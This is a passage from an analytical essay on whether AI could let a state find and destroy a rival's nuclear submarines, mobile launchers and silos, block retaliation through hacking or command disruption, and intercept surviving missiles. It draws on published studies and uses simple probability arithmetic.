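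Pimpale's forecast of much cheaper military hardware weakens the objection about cost. If each drone cost $5 million, 100,000 would cost $500 billion, and a tenfold price cut would reduce that to $50 billion. Cheaper drones would still have trouble communicating quietly, and Stefanick thinks the submarine would notice any signal strong enough to travel even 10 kilometres.

### What AI adds by combining weak signals

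AI could find submarines by combining readings that are too weak to mean much alone. Suppose five submarines are in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres, Stefanick's rough figure for the Russian patrol areas and for the Chinese ones. If the attacker divides the area into 30,000 squares, each 10 kilometres across, the odds against a submarine being in any particular square are about 6,000 to 1.

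Suppose a sensor gives a faint reading that is ten times as likely if a submarine is there as if it isn't. One such reading cuts the odds against a submarine to 600 to 1. Three independent readings raise the chance of a submarine to 14%, and five raise it to 94%.

Combining different kinds of sensor works only if they cover the same place at about the same time and make independent mistakes. A magnetic sensor with a range of a kilometre will rarely be close enough to detect a submarine unless something else has already indicated where to look. A decoy that makes a submarine's noise and carries a strong magnet could fool acoustic and magnetic sensors at once.

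False alarms are the other difficulty. If the attacker checks all 30,000 squares every hour and one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, it gets 720 false alarms a day while looking for five submarines. Software then has to work out which contacts come from the same moving object. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. Better sensors can reduce the number of false alarms, but no tracking software can make up for information the sensors did not collect.

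*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. He considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Others expect much more. Asia Times reports a forecast that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, along with Chinese claims that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reply that such a system would need many connected layers of sensors and a lot of data on how particular submarines sound, which navies guard closely. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that intelligence collection near bases could help train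 detection systems, and mentions reports of drones over the American submarine base at Bangor.

### How long a search would take

Stefanick analyses a search under assumptions that favour the attacker. Five missile submarines each patrol a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the attacker knows the boundaries. It sends two attack submarines into each area. They travel at 10 kilometres an hour, detect everything within 10 kilometres and raise no false alarms, and the defender does nothing to stop them.

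If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find them all within 63 days:

600,000 ÷ (2 × 20 × 10) = 1,500 hours

Because the targets move, some enter water that the hunters have already searched, so it takes about 180 days to reach a 95% chance of finding any given target. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10%.

To reach that 95% chance in a day, the attacker would have to search 180 times as fast, for example with 180 hunters instead of 10, each detecting submarines at 100 kilometres instead of 10. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022. If AI doubled the detection range of the original 10 hunters, which would be a great achievement in sonar, the search would still take 90 days.

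The hunters also risk detection. If a defender's sensors would take an average of 30 days to find a hunter, and the hunter would take an average of 60 days to find the missile submarine, the defender has a two-thirds chance of finding the hunter first. A missile submarine can improve those odds by sailing past friendly sensors, which can then pick up anything following it. CIA analysts called this "delousing" during the Cold War.

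Russia and China are preparing their bastions for this contest. Russia is developing Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. In 2017 Chinese state media announced plans to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) calls China's wider build-up arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

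Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He expects new sensors, drones and AI to help defenders near their own coasts before they help attackers far from home. His paper is the most detailed public case for the submarine's survival, but the Pentagon reviewed it before publication, and it cannot establish what secret sensors can do.

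It also assumes fairly ordinary technical progress. In the earlier example, where AI speeds up design but not sea trials, ten years yield about 22 years of progress, so Stefanick's 20 years of progress would take about nine. His arguments about the cost and number of hunters would probably weaken first. The limits set by background noise and false alarms would last longer, because faster research would not increase the noise a submarine makes.

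### When the Americans could follow Soviet submarines

Scholars have overestimated the safety of submarines before. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued that American intelligence had tracked Soviet missile submarines and mobile missiles much better than most scholars believed. Soviet boats were noisy, and many had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. Seabed microphones could detect them there, and American attack submarines could then follow them. In 1978 the USS Batfish trailed a Soviet missile submarine for about six weeks.

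Pimpale writes that the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, likewise recalled that the navy "could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Pimpale's claim is compatible with Winter-Levy's view that a disarming strike was never within reach, since the untracked submarines could still have fired.

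The Americans owed this success to submarines much quieter than the Soviet ones, and to the Soviet navy's slowness to recognise its weakness. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985 that helped the Soviet navy understand how easily the Americans could follow its submarines. The Soviets then built quieter submarines, and longer-range missiles let them keep more of their fleet in bastions, which were defended waters close to home.

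Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage. Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. China's are probably noisier, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not count on finding them once a crisis had begun. The United States also has far fewer attack submarines than the 96 it had in 1985. A state project that secretly improved its sonar software could again leave a rival unaware of the danger, but the submarines would make much less noise for the software to detect.

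### Finding launchers from orbit

Mobile launchers are a better target for AI because satellites can photograph them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that more accurate weapons are making silos easier to destroy and better sensors are making concealed forces easier to find. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, sensors have become more varied and can watch for longer, and their data reaches analysts faster. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

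Their critics accept only parts of this argument. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking that American submarines are becoming vulnerable. A reviewer for ISSF, a scholarly forum on security studies, says that Lieber and Press rely on Cold War data for their case on submarines. The reviewer also thinks readers could get an exaggerated impression of how easily sensors can find mobile launchers. Lieber and Press used North Korea as their example for launchers, and Russia is about 140 times as large.

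Radar satellites have practical limits that maps of their coverage can conceal. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* explains that, of space-based radar's three modes, one detects only moving targets, so a launcher can escape detection by parking, and another has a narrow field of view. A satellite in low orbit also passes over quickly, so an attacker needs many satellites to shorten the time between observations.

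Image recognition can search the pictures much faster than people can, but launchers are rare. Suppose 100 launchers are on the road among a million other large vehicles. Software that recognises 99% of launchers and mistakes one ordinary vehicle in a thousand for a launcher would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. If better AI raised a tenth as many false alarms, about half of its alarms would be correct. If the defender then added 300 decoys that the software could not tell from launchers, only about a fifth of its alarms would be correct.

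### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

When a launcher or submarine disappears from view, the area it could be in grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. In 30 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 30 kilometres in any direction:

π × 30² ≈ 2,800 square kilometres

A submarine at 5 knots, or about 9.3 kilometres an hour, can travel 222 kilometres in a day:

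π × 222² ≈ 155,000 square kilometres

| Time since last sighting | Launcher at 60 km/h | Submarine at 5 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 79 sq km | 2 sq km |
| 30 minutes | 2,800 sq km | 67 sq km |
| 2 hours | 45,000 sq km | 1,100 sq km |
| 1 day | 6.5 million sq km | 155,000 sq km |

The area where the launcher could be grows faster, but the submarine is harder to find again. A hunter with the speed and range in Stefanick's example would need about 32 days to sweep the submarine's 155,000 square kilometres once, and the submarine would keep moving during the search. A satellite could photograph the launcher's 2,800 square kilometres very quickly if it happened to be overhead.

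The circles overstate the area an attacker would have to search, because a heavy truck needs suitable roads and a submarine has to avoid land and shallow water. AI could narrow the area further by learning which roads and hiding places a unit tends to use. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might shrink the area an attacker has to search or bombard by orders of magnitude. Shorter revisit times would also help, since cutting them from 30 minutes to five makes the area 36 times smaller.

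An attacker might not need perfect tracking to destroy mobile missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007), a Chinese arms control scholar, studied whether a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles. He doubted that it could do so continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But he concluded that the launchers might still not survive, because the United States had enough warheads to attack large areas.

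*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, examines how remote sensing affects the survival of nuclear forces. A later paper by MacDonald, which Nikita Lalwani described to 80,000 Hours, sets out how a defender could respond. Nets over roads can interrupt tracking, so that each sighting goes out of date before the next. Decoys give the attacker more vehicles to follow and make it less sure which ones are real. In a crisis, the defender could also disable satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gaps in coverage, although this could provoke the war it wanted to avoid.

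Attackers can respond by launching more satellites to shorten the gaps in coverage, and by combining radar, infrared and radio sensors, which might expose a decoy that fools an ordinary camera.

### Whether AI helps the side that is hiding

In a 2019 article, Edward Geist and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal suggested that deception might be AI's "killer app" in war. AI that can generate convincing text and pictures could also generate false radio traffic, or coordinate decoys so that they behave like a real missile unit, and an attacker would have to doubt even its best evidence.

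Stefanick agrees that AI could help the hider but expects a smaller effect at sea. A navy can already play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, so AI would improve an existing trick. He also thinks AI will work better for defenders in their own waters, where fixed sensors can collect data continuously and they know what their own ships are doing.

Geist also argues, in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, that some of the problems in finding hidden forces are intractable, meaning that the computation they require grows too fast for any computer to handle. Matching sightings of vehicles is one example. If a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks before and after a gap in coverage, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair up the sightings. Computers can quickly find the best match between two pictures, but no known method is guaranteed to do so for a long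 series of them.

An advocate of superintelligence could fairly answer the argument about computation by saying that the attacker needs only a good solution, just as AI plays Go far better than people without examining every possible game. But greater intelligence cannot make up for missing evidence. If a launcher and a perfect decoy enter a tunnel and leave by different exits, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them, even a more intelligent program could not identify the launcher from those pictures.

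The advocate's better answer is that a superintelligence would find other evidence. It might discover a physical trace that nobody has thought to measure, or break into the networks that a rival uses to control its forces. Hacking could be very effective against mobile launchers if commanders record the launchers' locations. It would probably reveal less about submarines, because a submarine on patrol normally receives messages without transmitting, and its headquarters may know only its assigned area. Stefanick's 180-day estimate already assumes that the attacker knows that area.

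### Peacetime and crisis

The size of the search depends on when it happens, because in a crisis a rival can disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. The table shows the difference for a hypothetical state with 100 launchers and ten submarines that each carry 64 warheads, about the Russian average.

| | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers away from garrison | 10 | 90 |
| Submarines at sea | 2 | 7 |
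| Warheads at sea | 128 | 448 |
| Launchers and submarines to find | 12 | 97 |

The attacker has about eight times as many targets to find in the crisis as in peacetime. Even in peacetime, though, the two submarines carry enough warheads to devastate the attacker, so finding every launcher would not be enough. The launchers in garrison might also fire on warning if the defender detected the attack in time.

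In peacetime, the attacker can also try to follow submarines from the moment they leave port. Stefanick considers this the most plausible way to threaten a whole fleet, because searching for boats already at sea takes so long. But following every boat could occupy a large share of the attacker's own submarines for months or years. In a crisis over Taiwan, the US Navy would also need those submarines to attack Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

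An assessment can go wrong by combining the easiest parts of peacetime and war. It might assume that launchers are in garrison, as in peacetime, and that dozens of attack submarines are already searching the bastions, as in war. A rival that noticed so many attack submarines would probably send its launchers out of garrison and put more of its own submarines to sea.

A visible improvement in tracking could also end the peacetime conditions permanently. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles. It warns that states may respond by building more nuclear weapons, and that crises involving mobile missiles raise problems that few people have studied. The imaginary state could also respond by keeping five submarines at sea all the time instead of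 two, which would put 320 warheads there on an ordinary day.

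## Assessing whether retaliation could be blocked

An attacker that fails to find every weapon can still escape retaliation if the order to fire never gets through, or if the remaining weapons fail to launch or to reach their targets. If the attacker missed a single Russian submarine, which carries 16 missiles with about 64 warheads in total, it would have to stop nearly all of them.

### Stopping the order to fire

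Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American nuclear command system has more than 150 components. They include infrared satellites that detect missile launches, early-warning radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, fixed and mobile command posts, and the communications that link them.

The attacker wouldn't need to disable all 150, but it would have to block every route by which a valid order could reach a surviving weapon. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The curve of the Earth hides command aircraft from distant radars. Separate networks use different frequencies and software, and some equipment may not be digital. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that otherwise predicts AI will weaken deterrence, argues that an attacker could kill many of the people in the line of succession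 and shut down the internet without preventing an order to retaliate.

If an order to retaliate can travel by five independent routes and the attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each, the attacker has a 59% chance of blocking all five. With ten routes, the chance falls to 35%. But if all the routes share one software flaw, a single attack could block them together, and extra routes would add little protection. An assessor needs to know how different the routes are, but governments keep that information secret.

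Cutting every route might not prevent retaliation either. In Britain and Russia, an attack that silenced the government could trigger it. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which might order their commanders to fire if a nuclear strike destroyed Britain. Only the prime minister knows what the letters contain, so an attacker couldn't predict the response. By most published accounts, Russia's leaders switch on a system called Perimeter in a crisis, and it then checks for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it detects both, rockets broadcast the launch order as they fly over the missile fields.

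### What the hacking tests show

Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command system, and also the hardest to assess. AI has become much better at hacking. In 2026 one model completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. This is strong evidence that AI can carry out a long hacking operation by itself.

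Tests of intrusions into company networks are much weaker evidence about nuclear networks. A company's computers have to exchange data with customers, suppliers and the internet, whereas a nuclear network can stay separate from all of them. A failed intrusion into a nuclear network could also alert the target or start a war, while a failed test run has no such consequences. And the attacker would have to disable several networks at once. If it had a 60% chance of success against each of three independent networks, it would have a 22% chance of disabling all three.

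The objection about success rates is the most likely to weaken, because AI is improving quickly. If an attack had a 99% chance of disabling each network, the chance of disabling all three would be 97%. However, defenders can also use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

Better AI would not remove the difficulty of rehearsal. Since an attacker cannot safely test its software on the real network, it has to build a replica, which can only be as accurate as its knowledge of a very secret system. Suppose the software works in 95% of trials on the replica, but there is a one-in-four chance that the replica differs from the real network in a way that would make the attack fail. The true chance of success is then about 71%:

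0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.71

Another thousand trials on the replica would not reduce that one-in-four chance. Only better intelligence could, and to get it the attacker would probably have to keep spying on the network for months, risking discovery the whole time.

Winter-Levy therefore thinks a cyberattack could be more useful for delaying retaliation than for preventing it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly predicts that an attack on leaders and communications would gain the attacker minutes or hours, in which it could hunt for the remaining weapons. Such a delay would matter most against missiles in silos, which can escape destruction only by launching before the attacker's warheads arrive.

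### Launching before the warheads land

According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The usual answer to such a threat is launch on warning, in which satellites detect an attack, radars confirm it, and leaders then decide whether to fire.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response, which leaves at most 15 minutes to transmit the order and launch. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast, or from orbit, could reach some inland targets in under 10 minutes, destroying silos before leaders had decided how to respond.

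This would be hard to do on a large scale. Assigning two warheads to each of China's 343 silos would take 686 warheads. American submarines carry an average of about 80 each, so nine of the navy's 14 missile submarines would have to be close to China at the same time. The silo field at Hami, in western China, is about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest sea, so missiles aimed at it might take longer than 10 minutes to arrive. If every Chinese silo held an armed missile and 5% of those missiles were launched before being hit, 17 would be on their way to the United States.

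The three countries differ in how ready they are to launch on warning:

- **United States.** Silo missiles can launch within minutes of an order, which only the president can give. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, but to keep the ability to do it.
- **Russia.** Its published doctrine, revised in 2024, says that reliable information about an incoming ballistic missile attack could lead it to use nuclear weapons. This permits launch on warning without promising it.
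- **China.** It says it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it traditionally planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. The Pentagon believes it is now moving towards launch on warning, with new satellites and radars to support it.

The Pentagon's view of China is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Kristensen and colleagues that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. China could not retaliate with missiles that have no warheads, however early the warning came. Either some silo missiles already carry warheads or China has not finished the change. An attacker that wrongly assumed the missiles were unarmed could face dozens of armed ones.

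An attacker might also try to blind the warning system, but a government that lost its satellites and radars within the same few minutes could reasonably conclude that an attack had begun. Its leaders might still hesitate, since they know about past false alarms. The attacker would be gambling on how a few frightened people would behave. AI could perhaps help predict their behavior, but it could not guarantee it.

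### Intercepting missiles in flight

Weapons that launch successfully still have to reach their targets. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides a long-range missile's flight into three phases, each of which poses a different problem for the defence.

| Phase | Length | Advantage for the defence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3–5 minutes | One large, bright target, before it releases its warheads | Interceptors have to be close to the launch |
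| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20–30 minutes | More time, and one base can protect a large area | Decoys |
| Terminal, back in the atmosphere | Less than a minute | Air slows light decoys more than warheads | Each interceptor protects only a small area |

The American defence against long-range missiles is designed to intercept them in the midcourse phase. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, according to Sankaran and Fetter. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) explains that the United States built them to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea, not advanced ones from Russia or China.

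Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the defence fires four at each warhead, 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads. The chance that all four miss a particular warhead is 0.45⁴, or about 4%, so the chance of stopping all 11 is about 63%:

(1 − 0.45⁴)¹¹ ≈ 0.63

A twelfth warhead would face no defence. The calculation also assumes that interceptors miss for unrelated reasons. If a design fault or a misleading sensor reading caused the first miss, the other three interceptors might miss for the same reason.

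Decoys make the defence's odds much worse. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a warhead-shaped balloon follows the same path as a real warhead. The table shows what happens if each of the 11 warheads travels with decoys, and the defence can't tell the decoys from the warheads and divides its 44 interceptors equally among all the objects.

| Decoys with each warhead | Interceptors per object | Chance of stopping all 11 warheads, at 55% each | The same, at 90% each |
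|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 63% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 8% | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 31% |

AI could help in both ways the table suggests, by making interceptors more accurate and by telling warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy thinks machine learning could combine data from several sensors to expose decoys. But the software would need examples of the rival's decoys to learn from. The rival can hide them or fly misleading ones in missile tests that it knows the United States is watching.

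The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence, but the American Physical Society concludes that nobody has shown any existing system to be effective against a realistic attack by long-range missiles. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed an earlier version of the study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Their disagreement is about defending against a handful of North Korean missiles. The physicists did not examine defending against Russia or China, which they expect to be much harder.

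An attacker that had already destroyed most of its rival's arsenal would have fewer missiles to stop. If each interceptor had a 55% chance of hitting its target and the rival used no decoys, the attacker would need about eight interceptors per warhead, or 512 in total, for a 90% chance of stopping all 64 warheads from one Russian submarine. That is far more than the 44 ground-based interceptors the United States has, but well within the thousands that Pimpale thinks AI could make affordable. One convincing decoy per warhead would double the number of interceptors needed.

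### Why an orbiting defence needs so many interceptors

Attacking missiles during boost avoids most of the decoy problem, but the defender has only a few minutes to do it and can't base interceptors deep inside Russia or China. The defender can put interceptors in orbit, but each one circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is out of range for most of that time, so it takes a large number in orbit to have one within range when a missile takes off.

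Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated the number for several targets. Their estimate for the 110 silos at Hami shows how the method works:

1. The missiles in those silos probably burn for about 190 seconds. If the defence takes 30 seconds to detect a launch and release an interceptor, 160 remain.
2. At 4 kilometres a second, the interceptor travels 640 kilometres in that time. Adding the silo field's 25-kilometre radius gives a reach of 665 kilometres, or a circle of about 1.39 million square kilometres.
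3. The interceptors' orbits carry them over every part of the Earth between the latitude of Hami and the same latitude south of the equator, about 344 million square kilometres.

Dividing the larger area by the smaller gives 248 interceptors in orbit for each one within reach. Engaging all 110 missiles at once would therefore take about 27,300 interceptors. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation today, has roughly 10,500 satellites. The estimate assumes that one interceptor is fired at each missile, that none miss, and that interceptors reach full speed instantly. Firing two at each missile would double the number.

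The most quoted figure in this debate is that the United States would need 1,600 orbiting interceptors to stop one North Korean missile. It comes from the American Physical Society, which uses the number for two different attacks. The table shows both, along with the society's other estimates.

| Missiles launched together | Time from launch to firing an interceptor | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|
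| One Hwasong-15, liquid fuel | 65 seconds | 400 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 65 seconds | 1,600 |
| One Hwasong-18, solid fuel | 45 seconds | 1,600 |
| One Hwasong-18, with 30 seconds to decide | 75 seconds | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s, with 30 seconds to decide | 75 seconds | 36,000 |

The Hwasong-18 is harder to stop than the Hwasong-15 because it burns for only about 170 seconds, rather than 289. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says that more than 1,600 interceptors would "reliably destroy" one Hwasong-18, but the society's figure is the number needed to put just one interceptor within reach of the missile, and that interceptor could still miss.

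Some smaller estimates of the number of interceptors needed are also easy to misread. Lair and colleagues find that about 2,650 interceptors could engage 34 of Russia's new Sarmat missiles, but they count an interception as a success if it happens up to 100 seconds after the missile's engines stop. By then the missile may have released most of its warheads, and the interceptor would stop only those still on board.

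Some of Russia's missile submarines patrol the Barents Sea, more than 70 degrees north and far outside the area that the Hami constellation covers. Extending coverage to the poles at the same density would take about 50% more interceptors.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is trying to build such a defence. President Trump ordered the programme, known as Golden Dome, in January 2025. He later said it would be nearly 100% effective, cost about $175 billion and take about three years. The Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary*, which supports the programme, calls a complete national shield in three years "hard to envision".

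The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a missile defense system matching the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that about 60% of this would pay for 7,800 orbiting interceptors. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* notes that together they could engage only ten missiles at once. American intelligence expects North Korea alone to have 50 long-range missiles by 2035, according to the Atlantic Council. CBO also said the system would not be an "impenetrable shield" against an all-out attack, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

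Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours a larger figure, saying that a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. He was apparently rounding an estimate by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (Harrison, 2025) puts the cost of the most ambitious of six designs at $3.6 trillion. That design would also defend against drones, cruise missiles and aircraft, and could handle salvos of hundreds of missiles, so the money would buy more than Winter-Levy suggested. Harrison says it would still fall short of a nearly impenetrable shield and take almost two decades to complete.

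The same article puts the cost of a defence against long-range missiles at about $2.4 trillion if it relied mainly on orbiting interceptors, and $406 billion if it relied on ground-based ones. Harrison estimates that a defender needs roughly 1,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile in a salvo, but only two to four on the ground. The orbiting version, however, would cover most of the world, including American allies.

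The Pentagon has not published its design. The head of US Space Command objected that CBO had assessed a different system from the one planned, but Defense Daily's *The Golden Dome*, an opinion article, replies that CBO had no alternative because the design was secret. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has raised his own estimate to $185 billion. Defense One (2026) reports that he also told Congress boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable. Without orbiting interceptors, CBO's total would fall to $448 billion.

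The Pentagon has requested $17.5 billion for the programme for the 2027 financial year, according to Responsible Statecraft. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon plans a first test in 2028 and expects to take about a decade to field the system. So in late 2026 the United States still relied on the 44 older interceptors and had not committed to mass-producing orbiting ones.

### What AI could make cheaper

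Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike includes about 100,000 orbiting interceptors. CBO estimates that 7,800 interceptors would cost about $92 million each over 20 years, including replacements. At that price, 100,000 would cost more than $9 trillion over the same period. If AI cut costs tenfold, as Pimpale predicts for military hardware, the interceptors would cost about $46 billion a year, or roughly 5% of American defence spending. On those assumptions, cost would not rule out the plan.

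Much of the saving would have to come from cheaper rockets, though. Lair and colleagues estimate that the 27,300 interceptors for Hami would cost at least $118 billion to build and launch. About $82 billion of that is for launches, so even if AI made the interceptors free, the total would fall by less than a third. They assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million, which they consider unrealistically low. If interceptors cost much more, better engineering would save more. The satellites would last only about five years, so the owner would have to spend about $24 billion a year replacing them.

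AI could also shorten the time between detecting a launch and firing interceptors. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the constellation needed for Hami from about 33,000 interceptors to 23,000. But 15 seconds would leave no time for a person to decide whether to fire, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch by mistake.

Rivals could cancel that gain by building missiles that burn faster. If the missiles at Hami burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the defender would need nearly 1,200 interceptors in orbit for each missile instead of 248. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that such a missile would be only about 5% heavier. At Harrison's ratio of interceptors to missiles, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could engage about 100 missiles fired together, the full load of six Russian submarines. If shorter burns raised that ratio as much as they would at Hami,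 the same interceptors could engage only about 21 missiles, slightly more than one submarine carries.

Lair and colleagues describe several other responses. Each warhead could have its own small engine, so that one interceptor could no longer destroy them all after the missile's main engines stopped. Cheap unarmed rockets could use up interceptors. Russia and China have tested weapons that destroy satellites, and a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many interceptors at once. The American Physical Society adds that rivals might attack the first satellites to prevent the owner from completing the constellation.

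These responses take time too, so the attacker could start the war before its rival had replaced its missiles. But a rival already building new missiles can choose faster engines as soon as it learns that the United States intends to build an orbiting defence, years before that defence is ready. Orbiting interceptors could also attack satellites, including those that warn of a nuclear attack, which would give a rival another reason to treat their deployment as preparation for a first strike.

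### Weapons that avoid missile defences

Even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. The most familiar is the cruise missile, which flies like a small aircraft and can be carried by bombers, ships, submarines and trucks. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* says that the American systems for intercepting warheads high above the atmosphere are badly suited to stopping cruise missiles, because cruise missiles fly close to the ground. A defender needs separate sensors and interceptors, and ground-based radars cannot detect low-flying missiles that are still below the horizon.

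Cruise missiles are much slower than ballistic missiles, so fighter aircraft may have time to intercept them if sensors detect them early. Bombers carrying them must also survive the first strike and fly within range. Retaliation by cruise missile would therefore probably be smaller and less certain than by ballistic missile, but an attacker could not ignore it. Cheap sensors and software that quickly separates missiles from ordinary air traffic might help more in defending against cruise missiles than in orbital missile defence, because they could work alongside existing fighters.

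Torpedoes such as Russia's Poseidon can reach only coastal targets, but these include New York, Los Angeles and Shanghai, and the threat to a few of these cities could be enough to deter an attacker. The attacker would have to defend its main harbours before the strike and keep those defences working afterwards, because a torpedo might take days to arrive.

A state could also smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's territory before a war. Winter-Levy compares this to Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, which used drones smuggled deep into Russia. A hidden bomb would need no missile and would already be in place when the strike began. But the state that placed it would risk theft, an accident or discovery, and discovery could start a war. The state would also have to persuade its rival that the bombs existed without revealing where they were, because bombs the rival didn't know about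 could not deter it.

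## Judging the odds of the whole strike, and whether a leader would rely on them

An attacker needs every part of a disarming strike to work at the same time, so good odds for each part can still mean poor odds for the whole. Suppose a rival has eight missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all eight is only 66%:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

To have a 99% chance of destroying all eight, the attacker would need a 99.87% chance of destroying each one. It would have to cut its failure rate for each from one in 20 to about one in 800.

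Missile defence runs into the same arithmetic. If 12 warheads survive and the attacker has a 90% chance of stopping each, the chance that none arrives is 28%:

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

The table combines the two steps. It gives each submarine 64 warheads, about the Russian average, and assumes the defence stops 90% of them.

| Submarines that survive | Chance | Surviving warheads | Average number that arrive |
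|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 28% | 64 | 6 |
| Two or more | 6% | 128 or more | 13 or more |

Across all outcomes, the defence cuts the average number of arriving warheads from 26 to fewer than three. But it hardly changes the chance that none arrive, which stays at 66%, because even one surviving submarine would almost certainly get a warhead through. If the defence stopped 99% of warheads, the chance that none arrive would rise to 83%.

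These figures cover only submarines. If the attacker also had a 90% chance of eliminating all the silos, and the same chance for the mobile launchers and for the bombers, its chance of a perfect strike would fall to 48%.

### Errors that happen together

The calculation assumes that the attacker misses each submarine for a separate reason. But a navy may fit the same decoy or quieter pump to its whole fleet, and an attacker that doesn't know about it could lose track of every boat at once.

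Suppose each submarine still has a 5% chance of escaping, but the escapes all depend on one hidden countermeasure, so either all eight escape or none do. The attacker now has a 95% chance of destroying all eight, up from 66%. It also has a 5% chance of destroying none and facing 512 warheads. If the escapes were independent, that chance would be about one in 25 billion. The average number of surviving warheads is about 26 in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide the difference that matters most to a leader.

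Testing can't remove the risk that the rival has a countermeasure the tests missed. If there is a 5% chance of that, the attacker has at most a 95% chance of success, even with perfect test results.

One failure can also spoil several parts of the plan. If a spy tells the rival when the attack will come, the rival can send its submarines to sea, disperse its launchers and prepare its silo missiles to launch on warning.

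AI could lead several of the attacker's agencies to make the same error. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises a commentary which warns that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the military services will probably rely on the same models and overlapping data. The agencies might then seem to confirm one another's lists of submarine positions while all repeating the same mistake.

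### What counts as success

Most academic theorists think that any sizeable force that survives a first strike is enough to deter one. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, went further in 1969, writing that political leaders would see in advance that bringing even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities would be a catastrophic blunder. By his standard, a strike that let six warheads through would be a disaster. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that people who hold this view also regard attempts to threaten a rival's ability to retaliate as dangerous and pointless, since they frighten the rival without making anyone safe.

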